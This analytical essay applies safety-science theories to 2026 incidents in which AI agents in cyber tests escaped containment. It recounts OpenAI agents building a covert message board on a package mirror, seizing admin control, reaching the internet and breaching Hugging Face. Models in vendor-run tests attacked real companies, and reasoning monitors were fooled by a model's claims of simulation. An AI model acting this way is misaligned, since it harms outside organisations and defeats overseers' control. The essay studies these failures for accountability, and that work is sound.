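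Accepted risk is harder to distinguish from normalization of deviance, especially since NASA used almost the same phrase for its own decisions. An organization can knowingly accept a risk without changing its standard, so that any larger departure must still meet the original standard. Under normalization, a larger departure only has to resemble the previous one. AISI's open internet access is closer to accepted risk, since it was the institute's standard configuration rather than a departure from one.

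Outsiders can often establish that a standard existed and that someone noticed a departure from it. To learn whether people reinterpreted the departure as acceptable, an investigator needs to know what they wrote or said at the time. If someone noticed a problem and work carried on, the organization may have normalized the problem or misjudged it once, or the person who noticed may have told nobody.

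The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in 2025. In Willison's account, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger argues that companies are coming to trust the output of language models, and to drop human oversight, because nothing has gone badly wrong so far. His argument concerns how companies use AI products, so showing that a laboratory had come to accept models crossing the limits of its own tests would take separate evidence.

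### How OpenAI's staff met the warning signs

OpenAI's July incident is the best case for such a test, because its staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators' attention away from the design of the environment and management's decisions. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own reconstruction of the incident.

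On April 20, 2026, an agent wrote a file to the package mirror, which was meant only to supply software. This is the first such write OpenAI knows of, and the company does not report that anyone noticed it at the time. On May 8, another agent received a task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the mirror, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the mirror asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became an improvised message board. OpenAI had intended its agents to be isolated from one another in most training and testing.

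By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the mirror. Around the same time, an internal team saw unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did next. Work continued, and according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11. That model could also read what earlier agents had left on the mirror.

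On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the mirror. The next day, a security tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, the cyber test, and recognized that agents were using the mirror as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, for reasons OpenAI has not published.

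The agents' activity overloaded the mirror, which went down late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, they brought a rebuilt mirror online, blocked the known routes of attack and reported the flaw to the supplier. According to Willison, OpenAI also deleted the agents' messages. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

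Within a day, agents had reached the internet again through flaws that OpenAI did not yet know about. On July 8 they set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data.

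OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, its security tool reported unusual activity inside the company's systems, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. This was about eight weeks after the internal team's observation, around May 26, and a week after the attack ended.

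### Testing each decision

The table applies the four conditions to each point at which OpenAI's staff acted or could have acted.

| Date (2026) | Standard existed | Staff noticed | Staff treated it as acceptable | It became the new norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20: first file | Probably | No sign that they did | No | No |
| Around May 26: internet access and message board | Yes | Yes, one team | Unknown | Unknown |
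| June 27: alert | Yes | Yes | Possibly; the run continued | Unknown |
| July 5–6: takeover of the mirror | Yes | Yes | No; they shut it down | No |
| July 7: tests resume | Yes | In part | Unclear; they relied on the repair | No evidence |
| July 11–13: Hugging Face attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| July 19–20: alert and discovery | Yes | Yes | No; they stopped the tests | No |

The April file and the attack itself are cases of ignorance, so normalization can only explain what happened in between.

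OpenAI states in a single sentence that a team observed the activity in late May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a commentator's critical review, interprets this to mean that the team decided not to interfere, halt work or tell its superiors. The outcome is consistent with such a decision, but also with a team that assumed someone else was handling the problem, or that reported it to a colleague who did nothing. Some of OpenAI's agents had permission to use the web through a separate service, which may have made a forbidden connection look less remarkable. Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning, which is the evidence needed to choose between these explanations.

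The June 27 alert comes closest to normalization. Responders understood that agents were communicating through the mirror and moving through the network, and they let the run continue. Because the test asked models to hack, the responders may have seen network scanning as part of the exercise, and so reinterpreted a breach of the test's limits as normal behavior. But they could also have thought the activity improper and believed that the remaining safeguards would contain it, which would be an accepted but badly judged risk. The word "advised" also leaves unclear who had the authority to stop the run and whether that person knew of the alert.

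The response on July 5 does not fit Vaughan's pattern. At NASA, each deviation that was accepted made the next one easier to accept. If the June decision had set a new norm, the July 5 responders should have been inclined to tolerate what they found, but they took the server offline the same day.

The OpenAI case still has an uncomfortable resemblance to the shuttle program. NASA's booster manager gave more attention to parachutes than to joints because failed parachutes cost money. At OpenAI, the agents had controlled the mirror since June 26, but OpenAI responded fully only after the agents had put it out of service. The resemblance may be superficial, because responders apparently did not know in June how much control the agents had. However, an outage is harder to overlook than a quiet breach of a safeguard.

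The July 7 restart also resembles NASA's habit of making a repair and flying again. The repair seemed to work at first, when three attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. OpenAI has not said whether its staff relied on that result. At NASA, confidence had time to grow through flights without problems, while OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. One day of apparent success is too short to show that a new norm had formed.

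Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argued after the incident that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made once, at the start of the test. This is a simpler criticism of the restart, and it does not depend on norms. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Alabi proposes reconsidering whether a task should continue each time a model acquires a new ability. By July 6, OpenAI knew that its agents could take over a server that supported its tests, and it closed the routes it knew about. The company has not described who approved the restart or on what grounds, so it is unknown whether anyone asked if agents with this ability would find another route.

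The short time span doesn't rule out normalization. The shuttle had flown only 24 times in almost five years before the *Challenger* disaster, while an AI lab can run thousands of tests in a week, so repetition can quickly make a deviation seem normal. But Vaughan could trace the shift flight by flight in NASA's own charts, and no comparable record of OpenAI's decisions is public. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research covers only July 7 to July 13. It therefore starts after the decisions of May and June.

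### Who knew about the message board

OpenAI's own explanation suggests structural secrecy, because knowledge inside the company had not reached the people who needed it. OpenAI reports that during the repairs of July 5 and 6, the message board and the significance of the agents' communications "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on June 27.

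How OpenAI divided up its problems may be part of the reason. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI admits that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". It later concluded that the models had turned to improper strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI adds in its technical report that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it may take several specialist teams.

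A security engineer looking at the server on July 5 would see an intruder's foothold, remove it and close the hole. An alignment researcher would see that the agents had learned to work together without permission, and would expect them to try again. OpenAI's repair suggests that it took the engineer's view, though it has not published the discussions behind the repair. The agents had a new message board by July 8.

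The resemblance to NASA is only partial. NASA's senior officials knew about the O-ring damage but received an assessment that made it look harmless. If OpenAI's account is right, its incident leaders did not know that the message board existed, which is a plainer failure to pass on information. That would also limit what normalization can explain, because people cannot come to accept something they have never heard of. Normalization could still explain why the leaders were not told, since the responders of June 27 may have regarded the agents' behavior as tolerable and therefore seen no reason to alert anyone above them.

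Press accounts tend to blur this distinction. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* similarly describes OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both criticisms of the company are fair, because it is responsible for passing information between its teams. But neither addresses the main problem of how a fact that one team knew could remain unknown to those who had to act on it.

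OpenAI's explanation warrants caution because a company under investigation benefits if its leaders did not know. OpenAI's statement also covers only the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, not those who ran the research and the tests. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, who may be able to obtain the internal messages needed to test the explanation.

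Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, blames a "greedy company" in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, citing a New York Times report that two employees had e-mailed executives about inadequate monitoring. His explanation is close to the one the presidential commission favored for *Challenger*, in which managers see the danger and gamble. Vaughan rejected that explanation for NASA, but it could still be right about OpenAI. Outsiders who study OpenAI are working from a 37-page summary that the company wrote about itself, and Vaughan's experience suggests waiting for the original documents before deciding. The commission's summary volume had misled her, and she found out only when she read the originals.

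### What needed hindsight

OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have ...". It did not say that its staff should have responded earlier. The Next Web called the wording careful.

Hindsight makes such cases hard to judge fairly. Vaughan found that hindsight had led the commission's investigators to select evidence and witnesses that pointed to a bad decision. Anyone who reads OpenAI's timeline knowing how it ended will also give the May and June alerts more weight than they had among the other alerts of those months. OpenAI has not disclosed how many others there were.

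But hindsight is a weaker excuse here than the wording implies. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May could recognize that a boundary had failed without knowing about Hugging Face. The June responders worked out what the agents were doing while it was happening. Only the eventual harm was unknown, and containment standards exist so that staff can act before they know what the harm will be.

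The effect of an earlier response would also have depended on its timing. In late May, OpenAI had about two weeks before it began training the "highly persistent" model. OpenAI later found that the agents that created the second message board had been trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. Closing both in May might have prevented the models from learning to use them. Stopping a single run on June 27 would have done much less, since the mirror and the other runs would have remained. But a wider investigation that day might have uncovered the agents' control of the mirror eight days before responders found it.

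OpenAI's last clear chance to avoid the attack came on July 7, when it restarted its cyber tests. Four days later, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face. They would not have been running if OpenAI had kept the tests off until it understood how the agents were communicating. Axios and The Next Web focus on the earlier signals from May and June.

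## Trading thoroughness for efficiency

Normalization of deviance can explain a lapse only if someone noticed a warning sign. At Irregular, the security-testing company, nobody seems to have noticed one. In some of its tests between January and July 2026, models could reach the real internet, although the labs had told the models they could not. Neither Irregular nor the labs discovered this until late July. The lapse was a missing check. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel explains missing checks in general by what he calls the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO.

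### The principle and its everyday rules

Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2009) starts from the premise that people never have enough time and effort to do everything carefully, so they have to divide what they have between preparing an action and carrying it out. Hounsgaard's training slides on the principle (2018) also list mental effort, fatigue and staff numbers as scarce resources. Thoroughness means making sure beforehand that the conditions are right and that the action will have the intended effect. Efficiency means reaching the goal with as little time, money and effort as possible. People who prepare for too long may have no time left to act, but if they act too soon, they may overlook a condition that the action depended on.

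Trading thoroughness for efficiency is normal and usually succeeds. A mechanic who has fitted the same part a hundred times does not reread the manual, and the next part usually works too. If it fails, an investigator will call skipping the manual an error, although the mechanic did what had always worked before. Hollnagel therefore rejects the assumption that success and failure have different origins, and on his view people call an ordinary trade "human error" after it has turned out badly.

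Organizations tend to demand thoroughness and efficiency at once. Hollnagel's lecture slides *The ETTO Principle* (2013) cite the European Union's plan for a common airspace, which has goals for safety, capacity, cost-efficiency and the environment. Staff with such goals have to find the balance themselves, and after an accident their superiors can always say that the staff should have been more thorough.

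Hollnagel also collected the things people tell themselves when they trade thoroughness for efficiency. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a hospital safety newsletter, lists many of them, including "It looks fine", "It normally works" and "It's good enough for now". Two others are that a colleague has already checked something or will check it later.

The rules about colleagues are especially risky because if the person at the start of a process counts on a later check, and the person at the end counts on an earlier one, nobody checks. Suppose a careful inspector misses a fault 10 percent of the time. Two careful inspectors working independently would both miss it 1 percent of the time. But if each trusts the other and inspects only half the time, each misses the fault 55 percent of the time, and both miss it about 30 percent of the time, three times as often as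 one careful inspector working alone.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel and other safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is what managers, designers or customers believe happens, from work as done, which is what actually happens. Everyday trade-offs create a gap between the two, because a shortcut changes the work without changing the description of it. The gap is often harmless and sometimes useful, since the people doing the work know things that whoever wrote the procedure did not. It becomes dangerous when someone who doesn't see the work makes a decision that is safe only if the description is accurate.

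Snook's practical drift also concerns a gap between local practice and written rules. But work as imagined can be unwritten, such as a customer's belief about a supplier, and two organizations can hold different beliefs about the same work without either breaking a rule.

### Technical debt and safety debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. A software team takes on this debt when it releases code it knows it will have to improve, and the "interest" is the slower work that results until it makes the improvements. Some people now also speak of safety debt. The term has no settled definition, but a workable one is protective work that an organization knows it has postponed and still has to do.

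Trading thoroughness for efficiency is a choice made at one moment, but it can leave a debt, meaning postponed work that still needs to be done. Skipping a check on a single test leaves no debt if the test goes well, whereas putting off a monitoring system does, because every test runs without one until the team builds it. A fault that nobody knows about is not a debt, because nobody decided to postpone the repair.

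Safety debt is also easier to ignore than technical debt, which programmers notice in their own work each week. Safety debt may have no visible effect for years, and when it does cause harm, the people harmed may not be the ones who saved time by putting off safety work.

### Can the principle be wrong?

Critics can object to ETTO, as they can to the theories of drift, that no observation could count against it. If a team skips a check, the trade succeeds when the test goes well and fails when it goes badly. If the team makes the check and misses its deadline, it has traded efficiency for thoroughness.

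One reply is that Hollnagel was describing ordinary work rather than predicting accidents, and that his description helps investigators decide where to look. This is reasonable, but a description that fits all work cannot show why a particular lapse happened, let alone that production pressure caused it.

A better reply is to derive falsifiable claims from Hollnagel's principle. If success and failure have the same origin, staff should have prepared the tests that caused harm in much the same way as the harmless ones. Evidence that they were unusually careless with the harmful ones would count against the principle. If people rely on each other's checks, the missing checks should be concentrated where work passes from one group to another. If people skip checks to save time, teams with longer deadlines should check more. Outsiders can test the first two claims, at least roughly, on the lapses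 at Irregular. Testing the third would require a comparison between teams that nobody has published.

### The lapses at Irregular

Anthropic began reviewing its cyber tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. They involved six runs and three models, and the earliest dated from April. In four runs, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems then ran. In the remaining run, a model could not reach its intended target and broke into an unrelated company. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

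Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest known case back by about three months.

Three competitors had similar cases with the same vendor, Irregular. OpenAI learned from Irregular on July 29 that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta said its model had attacked another service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) adds that Meta's model changed the website's database and Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

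Google's case was the last to become public. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report and adds that the model stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Google had learned of the incidents at the end of July but did not think they required public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

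| Lab | Incidents disclosed | When they happened (2026) | When the lab disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Earliest in January | July 30; the fourth in September |
| OpenAI | 1 | Not published | August 4 |
| Meta | 1 | Early July | August 5 |
| Google | 3 | May | September 18 |

These numbers are not comparable, because Anthropic counts four runs against the same company as one incident. Irregular has published no total. It maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the disclosures stem from one issue in one evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents had a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared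 cause does not turn several incidents into one.

Hollnagel's claim about success and failure holds up well here, since the same faulty set-up produced both uneventful tests and attacks on strangers. Irregular reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs of the scenario it describes, although the environment had an internet connection. It puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's later search found additional tests with internet access, but these yielded only one further incident. A team that judged its preparation by results would therefore have seen success almost every time.

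Irregular has an interest in presenting its failure as a rare accident in otherwise normal work. Neither Irregular nor the labs have published how many runs had an open connection, which would show whether the failure was rare.

### Two ideas of the same network

The prompts for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ruled out internet access, which shows that those two labs expected the tests to run offline. Anthropic attributes the mismatch with the real network to both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". A misconfiguration means that someone got an agreed setting wrong, whereas in a misunderstanding the setting may be what one side intended. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the models were not supposed to get online. But a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own expectations about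 tests that typically did have internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, and it lists a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers among its lessons.

If some tests were meant to have internet access and others were not, an engineer who found a connection would have had no particular reason to report it. For a check to catch the problem, someone first had to write down which tests were meant to have access. The prompt came closest to such a record, so comparing it with the network would have exposed the problem.

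All this fits the rule of assuming that someone else has checked. A lab that hires a security company can reasonably trust it with network settings, and the company can reasonably expect customers to say what they need. At least five organizations, Irregular and four labs, could have discovered the open connection, but none is known to have done so before Anthropic's review. If each had independently had a 50 percent chance of noticing, all five would have missed it only about 3 percent of the time. Either the chance was much lower, or the labs were not checking independently because they all relied on Irregular.

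The evidence remains circumstantial. Nobody has published a message or interview in which an employee recalls assuming that the other side had checked. ETTO also usually describes people who adjust their own work to save effort, whereas here a setting could have been wrong from the start and stayed wrong because no one looked.

Hollnagel's practical advice fits this case better than his description of individual shortcuts. In a passage that the blogger mamund (2014) copied from the book, he warns that productivity would collapse if everyone tried to be thorough, and that the system would be at risk if everyone tried to be efficient. One solution is to insist on thoroughness where work passes between subsystems, if that transition is known to be critical. The handover from evaluator to lab is a transition between subsystems, but the parties do not seem to have regarded it as critical before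 July. Anthropic observes that a test range with only fictional scenarios can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

### What a thorough review would have cost

Irregular calls manual review insufficient, and Anthropic's figures make it possible to work out what it would have involved.

The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. If a person could read a transcript in five minutes, reading them all would take about 11,750 hours, roughly six years of full-time work. Reading a random sample would take less time but would probably miss the problem. If the sample contains a share *s* of all runs, the chance of including at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶.

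| Share of runs read | Transcripts | Hours at five minutes each | Chance of including an affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 118 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 1,175 | 47% |
| 39% | 54,992 | 4,583 | 95% |
| 100% | 141,006 | 11,750 | 100% |

Five minutes is a low estimate of the time needed to review a transcript. The runs in which Claude attacked real systems each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says that models usually strayed late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. A hurried reviewer could open the right transcript and still miss the attack.

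At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, reading everything would have cost about $1.2 million, or some $196,000 for each affected run. A large AI lab could pay that, but time is a harder limit. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least several thousand simulations. A 34-hour run would take up more than two-thirds of the shorter window, not counting any time for reading.

But Anthropic identified all three incidents within about a day of starting, not six years, because software did most of the searching. While a thorough review took people reading by hand a very long time, a lab that could have AI models search its transcripts could now do one quickly. Review habits had apparently not changed to reflect this. In fairness, Anthropic knew what to look for from OpenAI's recent disclosure, whereas a reviewer in May would have had to think of searching for unexpected internet access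 unprompted.

The fast review is the best-documented case of trading thoroughness for efficiency in this affair. Anthropic says it used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them, and with them the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR. The haste was still defensible, because a complete search would have delayed Anthropic's warning to Irregular and the affected organizations, which it sent on July 27, four days after the review began.

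Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cyber tests. People would need about 40 million hours to read them all at five minutes each. A simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

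The size of a review is a poor measure of its thoroughness, as the two-stage method shows. A filter that flagged 2 percent of the original 141,006 runs would leave about 2,820 transcripts, or 235 hours of reading. A random sample of that size would have only about an 11 percent chance of including at least one of the six affected runs, while a good filter could catch them all. The filter would probably flag more than 2 percent, because real cyber transcripts are full of network addresses.

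Searching for suspicious behavior is harder than searching for internet access, because the models are supposed to be attacking something. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity in its tests. Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, replied in The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling a testing service. Irregular's published account does not make clear whether it knew before the incidents that its monitoring was inadequate or learned this only from them. If it already knew, the missing tools were a safety debt rather than an unknown weakness.

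### Why nobody checked the network

Before each test, a short program could check whether the network was closed by trying to contact an outside address, and prevent the test from starting if it got an answer. Nobody had to read transcripts to find this out. If the check took ten seconds, it would add less than 0.03 percent to the length of a ten-hour run.

The check would have to cover every machine the model uses and try each possible path to the outside. Anthropic reports that the misconfiguration affected machines that Claude used during the test, so a program that ran only on the machine where the model started could have missed it. The check also would not reveal a flaw that nobody knew about, but these models used a path that was already open. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating internet access before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it later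 added that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described preventing such access as "basic control measures".

Lack of time is therefore a weak explanation for this omission. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressures in a Bloomberg interview in November, but also said that the company had corrected the settings the same day. The quick repair shows that closing the network did not take long. It does not prove that staff could easily have discovered the problem, since fixing a known fault is easier than finding one.

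Mental effort may have been scarcer than time. Running the check takes seconds, but someone first has to think of it, find out what the customer expects and take responsibility for stopping a test that fails. A turnaround of two or three days could matter indirectly, by leaving nobody free to ask a question they hadn't been assigned. This is plausible, but no published evidence shows it happened.

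The check would also have protected mainly other people. Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the lab was comparatively safe if a model got online. AISI's response to its near miss had the same weakness. An organization that weighs only its own losses can conclude in good faith that such a check isn't worth the effort.

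Irregular's choice of a fictional company name was a smaller case of the same kind. Irregular says it normally checks that such a name does not belong to a real business or website, but that this domain was not widely known and its initial review missed it. Anyone can look up even an obscure domain in the public registration system in seconds. Irregular also suggests that someone can register a matching domain after a fictional name has been chosen, which would call for repeated checks. Woodward complained that Irregular never says which explanation applies to this test. Testers could avoid the problem by using domains that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, but the ending would give a model an obvious clue that it was in an exercise.

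Hollnagel saw one advantage in leaving such checks to machines. In another passage quoted by mamund (2014), he writes that machines cannot make the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off unless it is designed or programmed into them. A program that tests the network before every run will not skip the test just because the last thousand runs were fine, although its owners may switch the program off when it delays them.

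When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the incident with the harmful software package because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced them too. A test of the network connection, by contrast, does not depend on anything the model writes.

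## Does production pressure cause the lapses?

The missing network check at Irregular would have taken seconds, so lack of time probably doesn't explain why it was missing. But some employees and outside critics blame the 2026 lapses on the rush to release new models. They argue that AI labs are under production pressure, that the pressure reaches the people who test models, that it leads those people to drop safeguards or put off improving them, and that the missing safeguards would have prevented the harm.

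The argument needs all four steps. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each step, given the steps before it, should be only about 41 percent confident of the whole argument, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. The argument can therefore be more likely to fail than to hold even if each step sounds convincing.

### Are the labs under pressure?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, describes the worries of more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us",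 and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

The article appeared four months after the attack on Hugging Face and describes fears about what executives may do next, so it is weaker evidence about the spring, when OpenAI's tests first went wrong. Alarmed employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

But there are earlier signs of pressure. According to the trade site Built In, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in late 2025 and told staff to drop everything and fix ChatGPT because Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on major benchmarks. The same article claims that OpenAI then rushed out its next model despite known risks, but the article is opinionated and the claim needs better support.

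David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, made a different complaint when he resigned in the fall of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". A company that looks for problems and then repairs its safeguards will have failures even when nobody is in a hurry. Competition may still explain why a company prefers trial and error, since the alternative is to wait until the safeguards are ready.

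Executives still have a choice when they face competition. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. But it accepted this setback only after the attack had caused harm.

Production pressure explains little by itself, because every leading lab is under pressure all the time and most tests harm nobody. Pressure can only explain why one test went wrong and another did not if it was stronger during the test that went wrong, or if it had removed a safeguard that the other test still had.

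### Does the pressure reach testing?

The most direct evidence is an exchange of e-mails at OpenAI. The New York Times reported it in September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprinted part of the report. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives told them the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

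OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report. He said that OpenAI had kept developing its safety work as its models improved but recognized that it had to improve faster, and that it had slowed some of its research. His reply defends OpenAI's general practice but does not establish whether the two employees were right about the tests.

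The exchange is unusually good evidence because it includes a warning about a specific safeguard and an answer that cites the schedule, and nothing changed afterwards. The Times reporters saw messages themselves, so the account does not rest on memory alone. The safeguard, monitoring during tests, was also missing in July.

The published account does not identify the models or tests that worried the two employees. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a prototype with no release date, so its tests can't have been rushed to meet one. But production pressure could still have affected them indirectly, because OpenAI tested the prototype alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, in the same environment. If executives were unwilling to delay product tests to add monitoring, the prototype's tests would have lacked monitoring too.

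Some evidence from inside OpenAI seems to point the other way, but it is compatible with the e-mails. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers say it punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". The two employees in the e-mails could also raise their concerns, but they got no answer that changed the tests.

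There are earlier reports of hurried testing at OpenAI. In 2024, according to techyes, an anonymous employee told The Washington Post that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

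These reports are about how well OpenAI measured its models, not how well it contained them. A shorter test could even be safer for outsiders, because OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the unauthorized message board. To find the limit of the agents' abilities in the cyber tests, OpenAI had allowed some of them far more computation for reasoning than its public products offer, and in this respect the thoroughness of the tests raised the risk.

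### Did safeguards give way to the pressure?

OpenAI's cyber tests lacked several safeguards that might have stopped the attack. Haste or cost could explain each gap, but so could at least one other reason.

| Missing safeguard | How pressure could explain it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Extending it to research would have taken staff and computing power from experiments | Coding agents work on real company systems, so they looked more dangerous than agents in a sandbox |
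| Instructions to stay within bounds | Poorly, since adding them takes little time | Researchers used the same generic instructions for all their models |
| Removal of unsolvable tasks | Checking 898 tasks takes a lot of skilled labor | Nobody foresaw how far agents would go to solve them |
| Extra monitoring after July 5 | OpenAI restarted the tests within two days | Responders believed they had fixed the fault |

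OpenAI's report does not indicate whether production pressure caused the lapses. It says that monitoring of models' reasoning had long concentrated on internal coding rather than research, but does not say why. It also says that many of the alignment methods OpenAI now applies more widely were in development well before the incident, so these improvements were unfinished when the attack happened. Managers may have understaffed the work to keep up with rivals, or the work may have been hard.

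The emergency response shows that stronger protections had been available all along, since OpenAI put them in place within days and didn't have to wait for new technology. From July 20, it required every workload in the affected research environment to use a stronger kind of sandbox. At first it also blocked all their outbound network access, and it later removed the package mirror.

These measures slow research, but that explains why OpenAI had gone without them only if somebody weighed the delay. It is also possible that nobody had thought the stricter rules necessary. To show that someone traded safeguards for speed, an investigator would need evidence such as a request for monitoring that a manager turned down, or a plan that lost its engineers to a product launch. The e-mails come closest, but they are a single exchange, and the published account does not specify which safeguards it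 was about.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

Nobody has published figures on whether hurried AI tests have weaker safeguards. The closest quantitative evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs. Under a 1992 law, the FDA began collecting fees from drug companies and in return accepted deadlines for its reviews. The target was six months for priority drugs and, at first, twelve months for the rest.

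In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times, looking for problems that emerged once patients were taking them.

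| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind on the label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

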